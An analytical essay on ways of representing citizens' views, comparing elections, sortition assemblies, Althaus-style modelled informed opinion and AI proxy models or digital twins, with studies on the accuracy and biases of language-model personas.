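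Of Guerrero's several reasons for giving each legislature a single issue, the main one is limited citizen capacity. A lottery gives some people more time, and a single issue reduces what they have to know. Someone who spends three years on water can learn a good deal about it, while a member of a general legislature has to vote on water, defence and pensions in the same month. Single-issue legislatures also keep attention on neglected subjects. When one or two disputes dominate a general legislature, lobbyists can get what they want on other issues without much notice, whereas a water chamber meets regardless of what else is in the news. A dispute over immigration also can't delay a law on rivers, because separate chambers handle the two issues.

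Greene (2026), in the book review *Lottocracy*, reports that a citizen would have a roughly 12 percent chance of serving at some point in her life. The federal chambers would offer 180,000 places over sixty years, which would give each of about 260 million American adults a chance of about one in 1,400, so most people would never help to write a national law. Most of the 12 percent must come from other bodies, presumably including the state and city chambers that the article also proposes.

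Dividing government by subject can create conflicts between chambers. A health chamber may want 500 more beds, while another chamber controls taxes and a third wants the same money for schools. An elected legislature settles such conflicts in one budget, often by trading votes. Guerrero concedes that budgeting, inconsistent policies and lost bargains are serious worries, but thinks better design can deal with them. Greene objects that he undervalues political competition. She argues that organised opponents have a reason to attack a bad plan, and that without parties, mass movements for reform would have no obvious way into government. An environmental movement with millions of supporters couldn't win seats by persuading people, because members would be chosen at random.

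Boston Review doubts that three years is long enough for ordinary people to learn to judge expert evidence for themselves, given how poorly many American adults read. It adds that members would leave as soon as they had learned the subject, and asks why, if more time makes better legislators, people shouldn't be drawn at eighteen and serve for life. Replacing a third of the members each year partly answers this, because two thirds of the chamber would always have at least a year's experience. But as the review points out, longer terms would produce members who know more and resemble the public less, and would leave fewer places for everyone else.

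## How would a computer model of each citizen's idealised view work?

A computer model could cover every citizen, whereas an assembly seats a hundred. Suppose the regional government wants to know how a retired bus driver would spend its health budget, and that he would choose more hospital beds. A proxy model tries to predict that answer from other facts about him. It may also predict his answer to a question he has not been asked, such as whether he would pay a higher local tax for the beds. An extrapolation estimates what he would want if he had studied the evidence that home nursing saves more lives for the same money. If he cares most about saving lives, his idealised view may favour home nursing.

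A politician who followed the proxy model would act as a delegate, while one who followed the extrapolation would be closer to a trustee, since he might vote against what the driver had told him.

Many proposals shift between predicting a citizen's answers and estimating their idealised view. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), for example, security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders imagine software that would understand your politics as well as you do, or better. Software that predicts your answers perfectly is still a proxy model. It can understand your politics better than you do only if you are wrong about your own preferences, and then it is estimating an idealised view. Most of their examples are proxy models, such as an assistant that guesses your vote on a new ballot measure from your earlier votes. But they also suggest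 proxies for children, animals and future generations. Future generations have no opinions to predict, so somebody would have to decide what is good for them.

Building an extrapolation takes six steps. The modeller first collects data about each person, then fits a model that links the data to opinions. The third step, which a proxy model skips, is to define the idealisation by stating what "better informed" involves and what about the person stays the same. The modeller then computes each person's idealised view, decides whether to ask the person if it is right, and combines all the views into one result.

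### What would a better-informed person want?

Moral philosophers worked on the third step long before anyone had the data for the first two. In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's future good is whatever they would desire now if they foresaw the consequences of every possible action. One difficulty is that informed people have different needs. A patient who can't decide about an operation has good reason to want a second opinion, but she wouldn't need one if she knew everything. Later philosophers, including Peter Railton in 1986, therefore asked what the informed self would want the actual self to want. Philosophers call these accounts ideal advisor theories.

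David Sobel raised several objections to them in 1994, and two matter here. A person's outlook changes over time, so his informed selves at thirty and at sixty may give conflicting advice. And some lives may be impossible to judge without living them. The bus driver can learn survival rates from a fact sheet, but not what it is like to be ill at home with a nurse calling twice a day.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asked a similar question about humanity as a whole, because he wanted to know what goal to give a machine far more intelligent than people. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred decides to take box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition, as opposed to his decision, is to have box B.

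Yudkowsky proposes a much more ambitious extrapolation, in which the machine estimates what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they want to be, and had spent longer growing up together. Under the third condition, a person's volition can differ from what he plans to do. If Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating, then killing Steve isn't part of his volition.

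The further the extrapolation goes, the less we should trust it, and Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of this problem. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. It is short if he would readily agree and long if he would find it incomprehensible. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, and "muddle" is how far it contradicts itself. The machine would act only where many people's volitions agree strongly, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the results became too chaotic, it would stop instead of guessing.

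Yudkowsky describes a goal but no method for reaching it. He calls the extrapolation "something complicated" and thinks it is hopeless to write it as an ordinary program. He also meant the machine to use the first extrapolation to find out what arrangement people would want, not as a system of government. People might want something else entirely.

### Setting everyone's test score to the maximum

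In 2003 the political scientist Scott Althaus published a way to estimate informed opinion from ordinary surveys. His method covers only the first of Yudkowsky's four conditions, knowing more. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij 2022) explains the method and bases its proposal on it.

The survey asks people which policies they support, records facts such as their age, income, religion and party, and gives them a short test of political knowledge. The test might ask who holds a particular office or which party has a majority in Congress. The researcher then fits a logistic regression, an equation that estimates the probability p that a person supports a policy. In its simplest form it is:

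log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × K + c₁ × X₁ + c₂ × X₂ + …

K is the person's test score, and each X is another fact about them. The numbers a, b and c are the same for everyone, and the computer picks the values that best fit people's answers. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1.

To estimate informed opinion, the researcher replaces each person's K with the highest possible score, leaves every X unchanged, and calculates p again. In an invented example, the equation for preferring home nurses to hospital beds is −1 + 2K + 0.5R, where K runs from 0 to 1 and R is 1 for retired people and 0 for everyone else. The bus driver is the first person in the table.

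| Person | Test score | Chance of preferring nurses | Chance with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired | 0.25 | 50% | 82% |
| Working | 0.75 | 62% | 73% |
| Working | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| Average | | 62% | 76% |

Informed support is 76 percent, 14 points above actual support, a gap Althaus calls a collective information effect. The equation keeps the effect of being retired, so the driver ends up at 82 percent. He would end up at 73 percent if the method simply gave everyone the opinions of the person with the best score.

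In this simple version, learning moves everyone's views in the same direction, because b is the same for everyone. A fuller version adds terms that multiply K by the other facts, so knowledge can make a landlord less keen on rent control and his tenant keener. Both versions assume that the difference between the views of well-informed and badly informed people of the same background is the difference that learning would make.

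In Althaus's American data, modelled informed opinion differed from actual opinion by an average of 6.5 percentage points for the public as a whole and 12.8 for individuals. The collective figure is smaller because some individual differences cancel out. Informed opinion was less conservative on social, environmental and equal rights questions, and more conservative on morality and the proper limits of government. The individual differences were larger for poor people, rural people and those who hadn't finished high school.

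These shifts usually leave election results unchanged. Ahlstrom-Vij cites Larry Bartels, who simulated six US presidential elections with fully informed voters and found the same winner every time. Similar studies found a likely change in one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones, where voters had more parties to move between. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that these studies hold the parties' programmes fixed. If modelled opinion decided elections, parties would write their programmes to suit it, so the effect might grow from one election to the next. That seems plausible, but it can't be shown by simulating past elections.

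### From a research tool to a way of deciding

The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2008), called himself a big fan of this research, partly because he is a libertarian and informed opinion tends to be more libertarian. But he found it awkward that economists could use the same technique on consumers or workers, and estimate what people would buy if they scored better on a test of "Consumer IQ". Ahlstrom-Vij answers that a vote affects everyone else, whereas choices about one's own life deserve more protection from interference.

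The philosopher Jason Brennan proposed using the technique in government, and described the proposal in the Los Angeles Times (2016) as a "simulated oracle". All citizens would state which candidates and policies they support, take a test of basic political knowledge and disclose their demographic details. Any statistician could then calculate what the same population would support if it were better informed. Brennan has said he would like to try this in Denmark or New Hampshire. He treats it as a form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Ahlstrom-Vij rejects the label, because his own version lets everyone take part and doesn't give more votes to people with high scores.

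In modelled democracy, a long face-to-face interview would replace the ballot paper. Interviewers would ask about voters' preferences and test their knowledge, and the modelled result would settle the election. Ahlstrom-Vij doesn't claim to have shown that any country should adopt it, and compares his paper to a pilot study. Voters can already try the idea with an online tool, linked from Cardiff University's *How to vote well*, that estimates how a British voter would probably have voted if fully informed.

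### An informed vote on Brexit

Ahlstrom-Vij's example is the 2016 referendum on whether Britain should leave the European Union. In 2017 the British Election Study, an academic survey, interviewed 2,194 people, asked how they had voted and gave them six knowledge questions. He dropped two questions that were too easy to distinguish informed from uninformed people, and scored everyone on the other four. After he removed non-voters and people with missing answers, 1,467 remained.

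Of these, 49.4 percent had voted Remain, slightly more than the 48.1 percent in the referendum. When he raised everyone's score to the maximum, support for Remain rose to 54.5 percent. "Fully informed" here means answering four questions correctly. He defends such short tests by arguing that people who know a lot about one area of politics usually know a lot about others. Short tests also agree fairly well with interviewers' impressions of how informed people are.

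He then ran the model twice more, holding different facts about people constant.

| Model | What stays the same when the score rises | Modelled Remain vote | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Income, living situation, gender, religion, age, ethnic group, education, work, marital status, region, party and union membership | 54.5% | +5.1 |
| Demographic | The same, without party and union membership | 55.7% | +6.3 |
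| Authoritarianism | The same as the main model, plus a score for authoritarian attitudes | 51.9% | +2.5 |

Holding something constant means assuming that learning more wouldn't change it. For example, a woman who supports the Conservatives because her parents did stays a Conservative in the main model however much she learns. The demographic model allows her party to change, so it can include any effect that knowledge has on her vote through her choice of party. The data can't show which model correctly describes how she would be if she were better informed.

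The authoritarianism score comes from three questions about respect for traditional British values, the death penalty and stiffer sentences. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks a model should normally leave the score out. People may be born with a tendency towards authoritarian attitudes, but whether it develops may depend on what they learn when they are young. Holding the score constant rules out any effect of that learning from the start.

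Yet this model fits the data best. It scores 0.24 on McFadden's measure of fit, where higher is better, compared with 0.20 for the main model and 0.14 for the demographic one. A statistician who cared only about predicting votes would therefore choose the version that Ahlstrom-Vij doubts most. Predicting votes well requires every fact about people that correlates with how they vote, including facts that might change if they were better informed, which a model of an informed person has to leave out.

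The method is useless if the modeller holds nothing constant, because everyone then gets the same average shift and the result describes nobody in particular. It is also useless if he holds all of a person's attitudes constant, because no amount of knowledge can then change her vote. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging the results of all the reasonable models, which here gives Remain about 54 percent, but people would still have to agree on which models are reasonable.

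All three models favour Remain, but the choice between them could matter in a close vote. Adding their shifts to the real referendum result gives Remain 53.2, 54.4 and 50.6 percent. Ordinary opinion polls also depend on how the data are analysed. The Straits Times' *It’s called ‘silicon sampling’ and it’s going to ruin public opinion polling* reports that in 2016 Nate Cohn of the New York Times gave five pollsters the same raw data, and their results differed by as much as five points.

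### Asking the person, and adding people up

A proxy model is simple to check in principle. Schneier and Sanders suggest the software could guess a voter's position and ask him whether the guess is right. His corrections would improve later guesses and show him how far to trust them. He could also choose how often the software consults him, so a voter who cares about hospitals but not harbours could answer the hospital questions himself.

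An extrapolation is harder to check, because if the driver denies that he would favour home nurses, the model may be wrong or he may just lack the information that would change his mind. Ahlstrom-Vij holds that a person's real preferences are his informed ones, citing the regret of someone who discovers that he backed a policy because of a factual mistake. That regret is easy to understand in a case like Fred's, where the choice depends on one fact. It is less clear that a voter who would support a different party or take a different view of punishment after years of study already has those preferences now.

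Yudkowsky is much more cautious about people extrapolating for each other. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. In the hospital example, someone would have to explain the case for nurses to the driver and accept his answer. This rule would protect the driver well, but explaining every decision to every citizen would take up the time the model was supposed to save.

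The last step, combining the individual estimates, also involves a choice. Ahlstrom-Vij averages the probabilities, so the driver counts as 0.82 of a vote for nurses and 0.18 of a vote for beds. If each person's software instead cast one whole vote, the driver's would go to nurses. The two rules can produce opposite results. Suppose 60 people each have a 55 percent chance of supporting a new tax and 40 people each have a 10 percent chance. Averaging gives 37 percent support, so the tax fails. If each person's software votes for the likelier option, the tax passes by 60 votes to 40.

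Neither rule takes account of how much people care. Yudkowsky's idea of coherence does, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. He gives no formula for the weights, and by the time he finished the essay, he no longer treated his rules about coherence as a fixed part of the plan.

### What does a language model add?

Althaus's method needs many people to answer the same questions in the same form. Ahlstrom-Vij's main model has to estimate 67 numbers, and by a common rule of thumb it needs at least ten people for each, or 670 in total. He wouldn't use such a model for an electorate of fewer than 1,000. The method also handles one question at a time, so a new bill would need a new survey. A language model can draw on an interview in which a person answers in their own words, and produce an answer about a bill that no survey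 has covered.

This makes it a natural tool for augmented democracy, an idea César Hidalgo, who studies complex systems, presented in a 2018 talk. Each citizen would have a software agent that learns his preferences and could vote for him on individual laws. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested part of the idea in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), using policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They asked people which of these policies they preferred, trained existing language models further on some of the answers, and compared the models' predictions with answers they had held back.

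The models predicted individual choices better than a "bundle rule", which assumes that people support every proposal of the candidate on their side of politics. That is useful for a voter who agrees with one party about school meals and the other about nuclear plants. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of participants also estimated the whole group's preferences better than using the sample alone. These results concern what the participants preferred at the time, so Gudiño and colleagues built a proxy model and didn't attempt an extrapolation.

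The AI twins in Pew's 2026 test were proxy models too. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) explains that each twin received the characteristics of one real survey respondent and answered independently of the others. Twins with similar backgrounds could therefore disagree, and researchers could compare each group of twins with the people it represented. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins still exaggerated differences between demographic groups.

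Liat Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes a system in which every citizen has an agent that reads and votes on every bill. Citizens would decide how much freedom to give their agents and when to step in. Lavi assumes that engineers will first solve problems such as bias and factual errors. She compares the agent to a lawyer, who represents the client's interests but knows the subject better than the client.

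That comparison obscures a choice between having the agent follow the driver's present view and having it follow an idealised one. Suppose the driver would vote for beds, but his agent reads the evidence in favour of home nurses. If the agent votes for beds, its expertise has not affected the vote. If it votes for nurses, it is following his idealised view, although nobody has defined how to idealise it.

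A developer could tell a language model to answer as the driver would if he were well informed. But that instruction doesn't specify which facts he learns, who picks them, or whether he studies for a month or ten years. Nor does it specify whether he keeps his party, his religion or his distrust of doctors. Anyone can see what a regression holds constant by reading its list of variables, but what a language model holds constant depends on its training and on the wording of the instruction.

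Developers could reduce the vagueness by specifying the evidence and the characteristics to preserve. They would still struggle to tell whether an answer changed because of the evidence or because the language model tends to favour that answer whoever it is imitating. A language model therefore makes the data and the computation easier but does not complete the third step.

### What has anyone tried so far?

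For *Filling the empty chair*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Jim Blom (2025) worked with the city of Rotterdam on a trial in which officials discussed policy with AI "digital representatives" of residents. Blom combined a language model with speech recognition and a synthetic voice so that officials could talk to them. He undertook the project because residents' contributions lose detail on the way to a decision. For one housing plan, the final report had reduced children's detailed ideas to three general recommendations.

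Personas built from full interview transcripts preserved more nuance and influenced the discussions, while those built from typical city documents were inadequate. The civil servants found that the personas challenged their assumptions about what neighbourhoods need, but worried that the personas might be inaccurate and that officials might use software to avoid talking to residents. Blom recruited interviewees from his own social network, so the trial can't show that the method would bring in people who seldom take part. The personas contributed to discussions but had no vote.

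Election campaigns have gone further, though only to win votes from real people. Key (2026), in *It's kind of like magic*, reports that the American company Aaru boasts that its technology is "used to select candidates for office". Prime Radiant, a British opinion research company, was working on a tool for a mayoral election that would suggest to canvassers what to discuss on each street. Simulated opinion can be mistaken for real opinion. In March 2026, for example, the news outlet Axios cited an Aaru figure on public trust in doctors and nurses without at first saying that it came from a simulation.

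There is less evidence about governments. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) claims that public institutions are increasingly turning to AI to anticipate how communities will react to policies, but names none. It also describes a test that the Collective Intelligence Project is developing for such tools. Researchers give a model demographic information about a real group and some of the group's past answers, ask it to predict the spread of answers to a new question, and compare the prediction with what the group said. The test can show whether a tool has lost minority views, but not whether governments should use simulated opinion at all.

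Singapore has a well-developed system of public consultation, and its Forward SG exercise engaged more than 200,000 people. In *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, Pereira and Xing write that AI might help future exercises of this kind by spotting patterns and recurring concerns.

None of these systems has cast a binding public vote, and no other AI proxy is known to have done so. Schneier and Sanders call voting by AI proxy far more speculative than using AI for advice. Lavi thinks the main obstacle may be political, because the leaders who would have to set up her system would lose power to it.

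## Whose present opinions does each method carry into a decision?

A public decision can represent the retired bus driver, who wants more hospital beds, in two ways. The people who make it may resemble him in job, age, sex or schooling, which political scientists call descriptive representation. Or the decision may match what people like him want, whoever makes it. These don't always occur together. A chamber of lawyers could vote for everything bus drivers want. Even if bus drivers held seats in proportion to their numbers, those seats could all go to the few who follow politics closely and disagree with the rest.

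An AI model has no members, so it can offer only the second kind of likeness. Elections and lotteries can offer both, but they fail in different ways.

### Who gets elected

Working-class people are heavily underrepresented in American elected chambers. In *How to Elect More Working-Class Americans and Why It Matters*, Carnes and Lupu (2026) report that manual, service, clerical and informal work makes up 52 percent of the labour force, but only 10 percent of city council members and 2 percent of state legislators and members of Congress came to office from such jobs. If Congress matched the labour force, about 280 of its 535 members would come from working-class jobs. In 2019, only 12 members had ever held one.

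Working-class candidates win about as often as others, so voters don't seem to be what keeps workers out of office. But workers made up only 1 percent of candidates in primaries for the US House of Representatives between 2008 and 2016. Few can give up their wages to campaign, and party officials know this, so they recruit professionals instead. Paying legislators more doesn't help, perhaps because it attracts professionals too. Workers are also underrepresented in other rich democracies, and *Working-Class Officeholding in the OECD* (Carnes and Lupu 2023) found that the usual explanations account for at most 30 percent of the gap.

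Parties can change who gets into parliament when they have to. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's yearly count, *Women in parliament in 2025*, women held 27.5 percent of parliamentary seats worldwide in January 2026, up from 11.3 percent in 1995. Among chambers renewed in 2025, women made up 30.9 percent of members elected or appointed where there was some form of quota and 23.3 percent where there was none. But progress on one characteristic doesn't carry over to others. Between 1976 and 2007, the share of women in US state legislatures rose from 8 to 24 percent, while the share of members from working-class jobs fell from 5 to 3 percent.

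Anyone can check these figures because politicians publish their career histories, but few people do. Carnes and Lupu found that citizens in Argentina, Britain and the United States overestimated how well workers were represented.

Legislators from working-class jobs tend to take more pro-worker positions on economic questions, so a chamber without them probably takes positions further from what workers want. But a lawyer who needs workers' votes can promise them the same policies. To learn whether elections carry people's opinions into decisions, we have to compare the opinions with the decisions.

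### Does policy follow the rich?

The best-known attempt is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in US national policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, recorded the positions of the main interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. In a regression that included all three, the middle group's influence fell almost to zero, while the influence of affluent people and interest groups remained substantial.

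Critics answered that the two income groups seldom disagree. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of both groups took the same side on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle group 47 percent. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that a regression has trouble separating two groups' influence when their opinions rise and fall together. His simulations suggested that the original regression could badly underestimate the middle group's influence.

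Gilens replied that people who get what they want only because the rich also want it have no influence. That is a good answer on who has power. Representativeness is the narrower question of whether the views that count resemble everyone's, and the critics' figures matter more there. If the rich alone had decided all 1,779 proposals, they would have gone against the middle group's majority on about one in ten.

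The same data show a gap between public opinion and policy that has little to do with income. Even when 80 percent of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43 percent of the time. Opponents can block a bill at many points in American lawmaking, so popular changes fail more often because the system favours the status quo than because the rich oppose them.

### What politicians think voters think

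A politician who wants to act as a delegate must also know what constituents want. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, asked 3,765 American politicians to estimate opinion in their own districts. In 2014, state politicians in both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans most of all. Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians generalise from the people who contact them, who were more often Republicans.

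Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate Politicians*, ran a similar test in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Representatives made large errors, often misjudged which side the majority was on, and were hardly more accurate than ordinary citizens who made the same guesses. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2023) found that most politicians in these four countries overestimated how right-wing voters were.

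These studies treat polls as the truth, but polls are unreliable on questions that people have barely considered, so some of the politicians' apparent error may be polling error. Polling errors are unlikely to run in the same direction in five countries, though, and a delegate who simply votes as he thinks his constituents want can't reflect their opinions more accurately than he guesses them.

### Who says yes to the lottery

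A lottery would produce an assembly that resembles the population if everyone it picked agreed to serve, but most don't. Usually 2 to 5 percent of those invited reply, though well-publicised national assemblies do better. Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 households in 2019 and heard back from about 6 percent. The German Bundestag's assembly on food policy wrote to 19,327 people in 2023 and got about 2,200 volunteers, or 11 percent, for 160 places.

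Vincent Jacquet (2017) interviewed Belgians who had turned down invitations to join citizens' assemblies. Some had other commitments or wanted to keep their time for family. Others felt unable to discuss politics, disliked speaking in public meetings, distrusted the political system or expected the assembly to change nothing. Quotas for age and education can't fully correct for most of these reasons, because shy or distrustful people can be of any age or education level.

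A quota may do little, as an invented example shows. Suppose graduates and non-graduates each make up half the public, and 70 percent of graduates and 30 percent of non-graduates are interested in politics. Interested people accept the invitation 6 percent of the time, and uninterested people 2 percent.

| Share interested in politics | Graduates | Non-graduates | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 70% | 30% | 50% |
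| Volunteers | 88% | 56% | 75% |
| Panel with an education quota | 88% | 56% | 72% |

Graduates make up 60 percent of the volunteers, but the quota reduces their share of the panel to 50 percent, so the panel matches the census on education. However, 72 percent of its members are interested in politics, compared with half the public, and a fairer draw from the same volunteers can't correct this difference.

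How much this matters depends on how far the two groups disagree. If 60 percent of interested people and 40 percent of the others want home nursing, the public is evenly split and the panel starts with about 54 percent in favour. That error is smaller than the 10-point sampling margin of a 100-person assembly. If support is 80 percent among interested people and 20 percent among the others, the panel starts at 63 percent, and a larger assembly would have the same error.

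Organisers can set quotas for attitudes as well as for census facts. Climate Assembly UK set one for how worried people were about climate change, and the German food assembly set one for vegetarians and vegans. A quota for interest in politics or trust in government is harder to set, because organisers need to know how common these attitudes are in the population, and only surveys can tell them. People who ignore invitations to assemblies probably refuse surveys too.

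Even so, sortition is much better than elections at choosing members whose backgrounds resemble the public's. A quota for occupation could fill half an assembly's seats with people from working-class jobs, if enough of them volunteered, and no elected national chamber comes near that share.

### Guessing which proposals Brazilians prefer

An AI model could include people who throw away the letter inviting them to a randomly selected assembly, if someone has data about them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) notes that researchers usually score AI representatives as delegates, by comparing their answers with the preferences people state now. That is the right comparison for a proxy model.

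In Gudiño's Brazilian experiment, reported in the first chapter of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, 267 volunteers compared 67 proposals by Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro online, two at a time, and made 8,719 choices. Six language models trained on the choices of half the volunteers then predicted those of the other half. The four models with the best reported scores were right 69 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

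The rule that assigns everyone the party line was harder to beat. When left-wing volunteers chose between a Lula proposal and one that wasn't in his programme, the rule predicted 71 percent of their choices correctly, while every model predicted at least 80 percent. The models were more accurate than the rule in 21 of 24 such comparisons. They also correctly predicted between 65 and 77 percent of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule cannot predict.

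In this test, however, the models were given only a volunteer's age, sex, education, location and political leaning. Two left-wing men of 26 with master's degrees from Rio de Janeiro would therefore get identical predictions. The models had learned what Brazilians of a certain type tend to prefer, which is more specific than a party line but doesn't capture how the two men differ. Some models also changed their answer in more than 30 percent of cases when the order of the two proposals was reversed.

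Predictions greatly improved estimates of the whole group's opinion when data were scarce. The answers of a random 5 percent of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in how popular the proposals were with all 267. Adding predictions for some of the volunteers left out of the sample raised this to about 75 percent. The experiment only tested estimates of these volunteers' opinion, and they had chosen to visit a political website, so it doesn't show that the method would recover the opinion of Brazilians in general.

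### Two hours of conversation

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions. A language model then used each transcript to predict how that person would answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

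People don't always give the same answers twice, so the researchers repeated the survey two weeks later and divided the model's score by each person's own consistency. On this scale, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports original results of 83 percent with the interview and 74 percent with only a demographic profile. The researchers have since rerun the test with Claude Opus 5.5, and the scores before this division are easier to interpret.

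| How the prediction was made | Share of answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview with the survey answers scores 72.8 percent, which is 92 percent of people's own consistency of 79.5 percent. Always picking the most common answer scores 75 percent by the same division. Measured from that baseline, the interview with the survey answers covers two thirds of the distance to a person's own consistency, while the demographic profile covers only a twentieth. Most of the gain doesn't require a two-hour interview, since the interview version still matched 67.1 percent of answers with 80 percent of the transcript removed.

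The models also portrayed people as more partisan than they are. The average correlation between an opinion and the person's ideology was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.57 in simulations based on demographic profiles, and 0.38 in simulations based on interviews and surveys. A government using such a model would therefore find fewer voters like the one who agrees with party A about hospitals and party B about nuclear plants, although finding them is one of the main reasons to ask about issues separately.

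### New questions are harder

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got less flattering results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built the twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They scored each twin's answer by how close it was to the person's own on the response scale. On a scale of 1 to 7, for example, a 6 from the twin and a 5 from the person scores 0.833.

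The full twins scored 0.748 on average, twins with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The 0.002 gain from the extra questions was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The questions helped more with ranking people, raising the correlation between twins and humans from 0.145 to 0.197. That is still about as weak as the correlation between height and intelligence, and it was lower on political questions.

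The two projects probably differ because of the questions they asked. Park and colleagues tested opinions on familiar subjects. They estimate that participants stated the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions in their interviews, and that another four in ten could be inferred. Peng and colleagues asked about subjects that participants' earlier answers had hardly covered. They also used an older model, GPT-4.1, but newer models didn't do much better. A bill can raise either kind of question. The driver's interview may well reveal what he thinks of hospital spending, but it is unlikely to reveal his opinion on a licensing scheme for home nurses that nobody has proposed before.

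In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins were also more willing than the real people to pay taxes for better healthcare, and their answers drew on facts that the people didn't know. In the hospital decision, a proxy model with both errors would be too willing to pay and would use survival rates that the driver doesn't know. It would then partly idealise him, even though nobody had decided that it should.

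Most tests also offer the model a fixed list of answers. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Too Open for Opinion?*, found that only 11 of 53 simulation studies included any open text. If the driver really wants the region to reopen his town's cottage hospital, a fixed-answer question about beds and nurses won't reveal that, however accurately the model predicts his answers.

### Right totals, wrong people

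Suppose 60 of 100 citizens want beds and 40 want home nurses. A model that predicts "beds" for everyone is right about 60 people but wrongly shows unanimous support. A second model randomly assigns 60 people the answer "beds" and 40 the answer "nurses". Its totals are exactly right, but on average it is right about only 52 people (36 who want beds and 16 who want nurses). A model's accuracy about individuals therefore has to be measured separately from its accuracy about the public as a whole.

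A model's totals can be right even when it gets individuals wrong, because errors in different directions cancel. If the model wrongly predicts that one citizen prefers beds and another prefers nurses, the count doesn't change. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, however many people are simulated. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average, which they liken to the error from asking about ten people at random. A simple random sample of 100 would typically have an error less than a third as large.

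Models often estimate a population's overall opinions from general knowledge of that population. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated people from the European Social Survey, covering 30 countries and 42 questions. When the model was given only a person's age, birth year and gender, the simulated country averages had no relation to the real ones. Adding the name of the country raised the typical correlation to 0.52, but adding more personal details did not consistently improve the results. Predictions about individuals were almost worthless with every description. Averaging the real survey results of neighbouring countries estimated the level of a country's answers more accurately than any version of the model. Wang used two small models that are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

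In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), Jia, Sharma and colleagues found a milder form of the same pattern with newer models. They built personas of Dutch survey panel members from answers given before 2023 and compared them with the same people's later answers. Giving GPT-5.4 each person's earlier answers reduced the distance between the simulated and real spread of answers by about 40 percent, but raised the share of individual answers it got exactly right only from 48 to 53 percent. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from personality tests, where predictions with a low average error often just stay near the population average.

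If the region only wants to know how many people favour beds, a model that gets the total right is useful, and so is an ordinary poll. Individual errors matter if the region wants to know what the patients of one clinic think, or if each citizen's software casts his vote. A citizen whose proxy votes against his views is misrepresented even if the opposite mistake by a stranger's proxy keeps the total right.

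### Whose answers the models get wrong

Education gives the most consistent advantage across the three methods. Gudiño's models predicted graduates better than non-graduates, and Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. Largely the same people are more likely to hold office and to volunteer for assemblies. People with less education are therefore at a disadvantage under all three methods unless somebody corrects for it. Assemblies correct for it with an education quota, and richer data seem to do something similar for models. In Park and colleagues' latest results, the accuracy gap between educational groups shrank from 6.9 points with demographic profiles to 2.7 with interviews and surveys. The remaining gap is smaller than the difference in how consistently the groups answer for themselves.

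The evidence on politics is less consistent. All six Brazilian models did worse for conservatives and centrists than for people on the left, while the American twins did best for moderates and worst for those at the extremes. Gudiño trained on equal numbers from each side for this comparison, so the shortage of conservatives among his volunteers doesn't explain his result. These findings come from a few models and two countries, so a developer would need to test for this bias in each new place.

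The people whom AI models represent worst may not belong to any census group. Jia and colleagues found only small differences in accuracy by gender, age and household type, but their personas did worst for people with unusual combinations of answers. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) suggests a reason. On political questions, the nine small models tested gained about as much from a person's demographic profile as from their earlier opinions. A model that relies on the profile will do well for people who share the typical views of their demographic group and badly for those who don't, and an audit that compares average accuracy by gender or age won't detect this.

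| Method | Persons it misses | Present opinions it misses | Can outsiders measure the gap? |
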